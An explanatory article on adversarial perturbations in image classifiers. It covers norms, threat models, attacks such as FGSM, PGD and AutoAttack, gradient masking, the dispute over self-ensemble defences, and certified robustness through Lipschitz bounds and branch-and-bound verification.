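# Vulnerability of Neural Networks to Adversarial Perturbations: Measurement, Degree and Causes

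## What adversarial perturbations are

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that a machine learning model gets the changed input wrong. In the best-known cases, from image recognition, someone alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network that named the original correctly gives a confident wrong answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They have known of the effect in neural networks since 2013, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still treat it as an open problem because networks remain far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work on defences.

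### Classifiers, losses and boundaries

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each is usually stored in 8 bits as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers mostly divide these numbers by 255, so that every value lies between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright).

Most of the measurements use two public collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes. At the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, each photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers. Either list is a vector x, a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

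A classifier maps that vector to a list of scores, one per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the raw scores are called logits. A final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which people interpret as probabilities.

During training, the loss measures how bad the network's answer is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, or how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input while the weights stay fixed. This gives the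 rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. An attacker can use these rates to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal. For example, a network classifies images on one side of a boundary as "cat" and images on the other side as "dog". The minimal adversarial distance of a correctly classified image is the size of the smallest change that makes the classification wrong, which is the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary.

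### The formal definition and its budget

Let f(x) now stand for the label that a classifier gives to x, and y for the correct label. In the standard definition, which Zhao (2026) sets out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, δ is an adversarial perturbation of x when

f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size that a given test allows. Many papers also require that the model classified the original input correctly, while some count any change of answer as a success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. All these definitions assume that a change within the budget leaves the true class the same, so that an image of a dog still shows a dog after its pixels are slightly altered.

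The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of how large a list of changes is. Several norms are in use, and which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. For example, suppose a photograph of a field is shrunk to four grey pixels, with values 0.55 and 0.52 on top and 0.50 and 0.50 below. A crude classifier labels an image "outdoors" whenever the top two values add up to more than the bottom two, and here they do, by 0.07. An attacker can flip the label by darkening one top pixel by 0.08, or by darkening both top pixels by 0.02 and brightening both bottom ones by 0.02. Either change turns the difference into −0.01.

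| Norm | What it measures | One pixel changed by 0.08 | Four pixels changed by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length (root of the sum of squares) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ℓ0 | number of changed values | 1 | 4 |

A budget of 0.03 in ℓ∞ permits only the spread-out change. A budget of one pixel in ℓ0 permits only the concentrated one.

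The most common test on CIFAR-10 uses the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Each of an image's 3,072 values may change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. All the values may change at once, each either up or down. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, also covers two other standard budgets, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 value by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

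### Threat models and two kinds of accuracy

The norm and budget are parts of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes only a limited number of times. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests because of an old principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They also consider a stated threat model necessary for scientific research on robustness, because no experiment could refute a bare claim that a model "is robust".

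Norm budgets describe real attackers poorly. Someone writing malware needs the program to keep working but has no reason to keep the changes small. Carlini and colleagues concede this but still defend norm budgets. They argue that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, though a model that withstands them may still fail elsewhere. This argument seems right, and it implies that good scores on these tests are less trustworthy than bad ones.

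Each model gets two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation found within the budget. Nobody can search every point within 8/255 of an image, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower it.

Clean and robust accuracy can differ widely. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard WideResNet-28-10, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, that had 94.78% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on perturbed inputs generated against it as it learns. Defended models do much better. *VanillaBench* lists a leading one with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, though it still misclassifies about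 a quarter of the images under attack.

### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers predate the success of deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces them to spam filtering. Researchers studied how a sender could get past a linear filter, which adds up weighted evidence from the words in a message. Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade.

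*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), altered inputs by following the gradient of the classifier's score downhill while staying within a maximum distance of the original. As a demonstration, it altered a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier classified it as a "7", although the result looked only faintly like a 7. The more serious test was on detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove them without breaking the file, so the method only added them. Five to ten additions were enough to get past a linear detector almost every time.

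The neural networks in that study at first looked much safer. Biggio and colleagues traced this to regions where the score was flat, with a gradient close to zero, so the search stalled at the start. The attack worked far better when they added a term that drew the search towards legitimate files. This was an early sign that an attack may fail because its search is weak, even when the model is not robust.

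Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This problem can't be solved exactly for a neural network, so they used a numerical optimiser that balanced the size of the change against the loss for the wrong label. It succeeded for every network and image they tried. They made AlexNet, which had recently transformed image recognition, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Across 64 such examples, pixel values typically changed by 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Many of the altered images also misled other networks.

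A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow optimisation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step based on the sign of the input gradient. The paper also contained the picture that made the subject famous, a photograph of a panda altered with FGSM. The ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet had recognised the panda in the original, but it labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with high confidence, although the two look the same to a human viewer (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). The perturbation was limited to ε = 0.007 in ℓ∞, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's rescaling of the pixels. Storing an image in 8 bits discards any finer differences, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should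 not change its answer over differences too small for the file to record.

### Why random noise of the same size does little

Adversarial perturbations can raise a network's error far more than random noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They trained three small networks, each with a test error of about 2%, and for each one computed perturbations that raised its error to 100%. The average size of these perturbations was about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise of the same size, added to the same digits, gave errors between 2.2% and 2.6%. In another test they increased the noise to 1.0, the full range from black to white, and the network still classified 51% of the digits correctly, although people could hardly read them.

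Suppose the decision boundary near an image is roughly flat and lies at distance r. An adversarial perturbation takes the shortest path to the boundary, which is the perpendicular. Only the component of a random step along that perpendicular changes the distance to the boundary, and this component is tiny in a space of many dimensions. In d dimensions, the squares of the d components of a step of length 1 add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and each component is typically about 1/√d. A random step therefore has to be about √d times r to reach the boundary. The factor √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and close to 400 for ImageNet, where noise that strong is plainly visible.

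Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this √d rule for linear classifiers and extended it to slightly curved boundaries. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same scaling for both kinds of noise. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who may use only m randomly drawn directions but can pick the worst combination of them. The necessary size then falls to √(d/m) times r. If m is one hundredth of d, that is ten times the minimum, whereas pure noise on ImageNet needs 400 times the minimum. On two ImageNet networks, the measured sizes matched this formula to within about 4% on average, which suggests that the boundaries of real networks are fairly flat near real images.

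For the same reason, testing with random noise is a bad way to discover the problem. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who can follow a gradient can search for it directly.

This leaves the questions of how vulnerable networks are and why. The degree of vulnerability varies by network and by image. At 8/255, one CIFAR-10 network loses all its accuracy, while another still classifies three quarters of the test images correctly, and some images lie much closer to a boundary than others. As for the cause, Szegedy and colleagues asked in 2013 how a network that generalises well to new images can misclassify images that look just like them.

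## Measuring robustness with attacks

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable at that point, because it produces a perturbed image that anyone can check. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial perturbation exists within the budget, or that the search missed one. If a network misclassifies 450 of 1,000 images after an attack, its true robust accuracy on those 1,000 images is at most 55% and could be as low as 0%.

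Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested 49 models from recent papers on defences, using the original networks where they could get them. They found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one model. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those.

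### One step along the gradient

An attack usually looks for a perturbation δ that raises the loss L. Nobody can maximise the loss of a deep network exactly, but over a short distance a straight-line function often approximates it well. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ = L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

An ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ to between −ε and ε, whatever happens to the other pixels. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, so the best step is

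δ = ε · sign(g).

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient and moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, or ε‖g‖₁.

The best step is different in other norms. An ℓ2 budget limits the length of δ to ε, so g·δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. This gives δ = εg/‖g‖₂ and a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, so the attacker should use the whole budget on the pixel whose gradient is largest in absolute value. For example, if an image has two pixels with gradients of 4 and −3, and the budget is 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.5 under ℓ2 and 0.4 under ℓ1.

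| Norm of the budget | Best step | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | (0.08, −0.06) | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.4 |

All three follow from Hölder's inequality. Whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, g·δ is at most ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p, and some δ always reaches this limit. A budget of ε in the ℓp norm can therefore raise the approximated loss by up to ε‖g‖_q. The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own.

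For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the sign step is the worst possible perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball, because the loss depends on the image only through one weighted sum of its pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a sign step with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a neural network, the loss surface is curved, so the gradient at x may poorly predict the loss at the end of the step. A single step that fails to fool the network is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

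### Many small steps

The obvious improvement is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, presented the fast gradient sign method as the one-step case of projected gradient descent (PGD), which has the update rule

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is a projection back into the allowed region. In the usual ℓ∞ version, the attack runs as follows:

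1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.025. If the random start puts it at 0.56, two upward steps take it to 0.61, and the projection returns it to 0.60. An ℓ2 version steps along the normalised gradient instead, and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε. Since the loss may have several peaks inside the ball, careful testers repeat the attack from several random starts and count the model as failing on an image if any run succeeds.

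Running an attack for more steps does not necessarily make it stronger. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on four robust models and found that the loss levelled off after a few steps, except when the step size was extremely small, which gave no better final results.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) examined whether the path of an attack reveals more than its outcome. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey images of clothing. At ε = 0.1, an ordinarily trained network classified none of the 10,000 test images correctly. A network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 scored 73% at ε = 0.1 but 8% at ε = 0.2. Another, trained with a budget of 0.2, scored 75% and 68% respectively.

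The loss rose along nearly identical curves in the two adversarially trained networks, and Durgule concluded that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the large difference in accuracy appears only at ε = 0.2, while the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust. The results on gradient directions are more convincing. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 means the same direction) was 0.76 for one network and 0.20 for the other, although their robust accuracies at that budget were only two points apart. It seems that an attack's path can be fairly straight in one network and winding in another that is about equally robust.

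### Searching for the smallest perturbation

PGD is a fixed-budget attack, which searches for the highest loss within a given ε. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The size of the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the image's minimal adversarial distance. An image counts as robust at ε if its estimated distance is greater than ε, so one run over a test set gives robust accuracy at every budget, which can be plotted as a robustness–perturbation curve.

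The optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 was an attack of this kind. The Carlini–Wagner attack of 2017 kept the idea but changed the loss. In its basic ℓ2 form, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0),

where m is the logit margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The second term reaches zero once another class catches up with the correct one, and from then on only the size of δ matters. If the constant c is too small, the optimiser keeps δ small and never crosses the decision boundary. If c is too large, it tends to cross with a needlessly large perturbation. The attack therefore runs many times to search for a good value of c, which makes it slow.

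DeepFool, from 2016, is much faster. It applies the straight-line approximation to the margin instead of the loss. By the dual-norm rule, a perturbation of size ε can lower the approximated margin by at most ε‖∇m‖_q, so the estimated distance to the boundary is

m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖_q.

In the ℓ2 norm, a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4 give an estimated distance of 2/4 = 0.5 to the decision boundary. DeepFool makes this estimate for each rival class, steps to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, so there may be another one closer to the original input.

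The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from 2021, combines PGD steps with a changing perturbation budget ε. It shrinks ε when the current point is misclassified and enlarges it otherwise, then projects the point into the resized ball. The adjustments get smaller over time, so the search settles near the decision boundary.

### AutoAttack

Each of these methods can fail on some networks, and PGD also depends on settings that a tester may choose badly. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

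AutoAttack starts with APGD-CE, a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size. The initial step size is 2ε. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point it has found.

APGD-T runs the same search with a different loss, aiming in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The change of loss matters because cross-entropy has a weakness. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient is almost zero, and rounding in the computer can make it exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of the network's answers. Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by another difference between logits:

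DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Any constant multiplying the logits cancels out. APGD-T uses a variant of this ratio for each target class.

The other two attacks are FAB-T and Square Attack. FAB-T is a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it steps towards an approximated boundary, but it also pulls the point back towards the original image. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 queries, changing random square patches of the image and keeping the changes that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

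Croce and Hein's results show why the set of attacks needs variety. The table compares four CIFAR-10 defences, published in 2019 and 2020 by Carmon et al., Atzmon et al., Xiao et al. and Pang et al. Each perturbation is limited to about 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm, and the figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four | Originally reported |
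|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.7 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

Carmon's network was adversarially trained, and the four attacks give roughly the same robust accuracy for it. On Pang's network, APGD-CE alone would have given a robust accuracy of 89.5%, when the correct figure is zero. FAB-T found no adversarial examples on Xiao's network, where random search did best. Atzmon's network had the logit problem, with almost all its gradient values exactly zero. Ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate result once Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

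The full set is often more than a tester needs. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?* (2025), removed its attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three robust networks without masked gradients, APGD-CE and APGD-T found almost every adversarial example that the full set found. Adding the other two attacks raised the number of queries per image from roughly 1,300 to about 6,000. On a fourth network, whose defence relied on masking its gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 76% to 87%.

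### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are a poor guide for attacks, making the model look more robust than it is. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes it geometrically. True robustness moves the decision boundary farther from the image, while masking can leave the boundary in place and change where the gradient points. The paper also treats masking as a matter of degree, which fits the table above better than a yes-or-no label.

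The problem became notorious in 2018. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one major conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, and found that seven relied on masking. As *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) summarises their work, masked gradients came in three kinds:

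- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values or compresses the image.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use.

Athalye and colleagues developed attacks for all three. Against shattered gradients, an attacker can run the real defence forwards but replace the operation that causes the problem with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Against randomness, the attacker can average gradients over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. AutoAttack's version for randomised defences averages 20 gradients at each step.

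A tester should be suspicious of results that fail any of three checks. First, an attack that takes many small steps, such as PGD, should beat one that takes a single large step, since it can do anything that the single step can. Second, an attack that uses gradients should normally beat one that doesn't. In the table, Xiao's network fails this check, because Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered its accuracy further than any gradient attack did. Third, an attack with an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to 0%, because the attacker could replace the image with any other. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on ballots, a PGD-like attack using cross-entropy left one network with 16% accuracy even when every pixel could take any value. The attack had plainly failed, so its results at small budgets weren't evidence of robustness either.

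A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the expected warning signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned that researchers had begun to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test. Masking can arise by accident, for example when researchers train a network against single-step attacks.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

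A defence must be tested with an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of how that defence works. In the white-box threat model, an attacker who knows the weights also knows whether the network compresses its inputs or adds random noise, and can plan around it. A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can't be tailored to a defence that appeared later. Developers who keep changing a design until AutoAttack fails may also end up with one that resists only AutoAttack.

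*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports severe gradient masking in classifiers with a small extra network placed in front of them. The masking occurred even though the combined model is fully differentiable, with no rounding or compression to shatter the gradients. Square Attack could partly get around it, but choosing at random among several such models defeated Square Attack too. On CIFAR-10, one of these randomised ensembles kept about 91% accuracy under the full AutoAttack at 8/255 but only about 18% under an adaptive attack. The 91% figure is far above that of any adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's comparison.

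### The dispute over self-ensembles

Adaptive attacks can go wrong as well, and a recent dispute involved errors in both directions. It began when Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that needed no adversarial training. Their network receives each image at four resolutions at once (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide), with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. They had also noticed that an attack on the network's final answer barely affects the activity in its intermediate layers, so an image of a dog altered so that the network classifies it as a car still produces mostly dog-like activity there. They therefore trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the results.

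CrossMax combines scores from several predictors, such as the layers of a network, to keep one badly fooled layer from dominating as it could in a simple average. It first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting score across predictors. When the predictors are layers of one network, each class's final score is its third-highest value across the layers. An attacker therefore has to fool several layers consistently to change the answer.

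The largest ensembles reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models at 8/255. The best adversarially trained models at the time reached 73.7% and 42.7%. The ensembles' CIFAR-10 result came from only 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. Attacks on the model also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, which made the claim of robustness more persuasive.

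In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that an adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of the multi-resolution self-ensemble defence to nearly zero. Fort replied in January 2025, in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, that the attack had exceeded the allowed pixel change of 8/255. It ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, and each round kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point. But each round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes accumulated. When Fort reran the code, the largest pixel change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues acknowledged the mistake.

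With the limit properly enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger model than the demonstration version the others had attacked. Fort also argued that some successful attacks had changed what the image showed. A lecture audience had agreed with the model that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two images and the audience was shown a short list of possible answers.

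The critics then corrected their attack and published the results in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025). They found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. Their adaptive attack, within the 8/255 limit, lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

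The corrected test used 100 images and the publicly released code, so it did not cover the largest ensembles from the original paper. Fort's figure comes from a different model, so the two results on CIFAR-100 may both be right. Still, the critics seem to be right on the main point. The defence has some robustness, but the tested version has far less than originally claimed. In Croce and Hein's comparison, an adversarially trained network from 2017 scored 44% on CIFAR-10, about four times the score of the tested defence.

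### Differences between implementations

The misplaced starting point in that dispute was one error in one program. In *AttackBench* (2025), Cinà, Rony and colleagues measured how much such details matter more generally. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and the attacks' original authors, then ran them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

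To compare the attacks, Cinà and colleagues recorded the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation found for each image. These perturbations gave the lowest known robustness–perturbation curve for each model. An attack's optimality score is 100% if its curve matches this one, and it falls as the area between the two curves grows. To include fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest ε at which each one succeeded.

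Different implementations of the same attack gave very different results. In the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. The ART version made five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its allowance before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm, the original code did worse, scoring 39.1% against 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib, which used the DLR loss by default instead of cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, including some that made attacks crash.

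The results also depended on the attack method. In the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, two versions of APGD scored highest, both above 97%, while the fast gradient sign method scored 63% and DeepFool 47%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed some smaller perturbations that another attack found.

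## Guaranteed bounds and average-case measures

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust at an input, because a different perturbation might still succeed. A guarantee requires a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget. The certified radius of an input is a distance within which such a proof shows that no perturbation changes the network's answer. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

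A certificate guarantees that a network's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) also stress that robustness and provability are separate properties. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. Another network may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it.

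### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L·r. Suppose this holds for a network's list of logits, with both distances measured in the ℓ2 norm. The most damaging way to move the logits is to lower the correct class and raise a rival by the same amount t. The list then moves by √(t² + t²) = √2·t, while the margin shrinks by 2t, which is √2 times as much. A perturbation of length r can therefore reduce the margin by at most √2·L·r, and the answer can't change within

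r = m(x) / (√2·L).

With a margin of 2 and L = 1, the certified radius is 1.41. The formula resembles DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary, but it replaces the gradient at one point with an upper bound on the gradient's size that holds everywhere, so the result is guaranteed. The formula needs only one run of the network.

A useful L is hard to find. One method that takes little computation is to multiply the constants of the layers, where a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The resulting bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Over 20 such pairs, the product grows to 4²⁰, or about a trillion,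 while the true constant is still 1. A margin of 10 then certifies a radius of about 7 with the true constant, but only about six trillionths with the product.

A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant L would not give an ordinary network a large certified radius. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a standard ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image and found that it fell from 10.2 to zero within about 0.07 of the image, so no valid certified radius there can exceed about 0.07, despite the large initial margin. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

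Such networks mostly use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the product of the layer constants stays at 1. Training must then produce large margins under this constraint. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to two billion parameters. Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra generated images, had 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). On ImageNet, one network reached 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, and another, trained for larger perturbations, reached 22.4% at a budget of 1.

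The method does not work for standard attention layers, the core of transformers, because they multiply the input by itself and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. Software errors can also invalidate a certificate. A common algorithm for computing a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a faulty program that certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

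### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

A Lipschitz constant covers the whole input space, but certifying a single image requires only a bound on the margin near that image. A verifier can compute this bound by passing ranges of possible values through the network, layer by layer.

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Let a and b be the perturbations of the two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and suppose that

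h₁ = ReLU(a + b),  h₂ = ReLU(a − b),  margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The network is robust if the margin stays positive for every allowed a and b. The simplest method tracks each neuron's range separately. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs at most 2, and the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't show that the network is robust. The bound is loose because both neurons can reach 2 at the same time only if a = 2, which isn't allowed.

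Linear bound propagation tracks how the neurons depend on the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the ReLU curve lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding these bounds for the two neurons cancels b and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ a + 2 ≤ 3. The margin is therefore at least −0.5, which is a tighter bound but still inconclusive.

Branch-and-bound then splits the problem according to whether a neuron is on or off, because a ReLU is exactly linear in either case.

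| Case | What the verifier knows | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≤ 2 | 0.5 |
| First neuron on | h₁ = a + b and h₂ ≤ (a − b + 2)/2 | −0.5 |
| First on, second on | h₁ + h₂ = 2a | 0.5 |
| First on, second off | h₁ + h₂ = a + b | 0.5 |

The case with the first neuron on is inconclusive, so the verifier splits it again on the second neuron. The margin is at least 0.5 in all three final cases, which completes the proof.

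A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. This can take very long because each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided neurons can produce more than a billion. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast on every network.

Good verifiers avoid most of the splits. The tool α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines to tighten the result, uses the information from each split when computing the bounds, and runs the calculations on a graphics processor. It won the annual verification competition in 2025, settling 2,575 problems in the main track with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) noted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the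 best tools were converging on this design.

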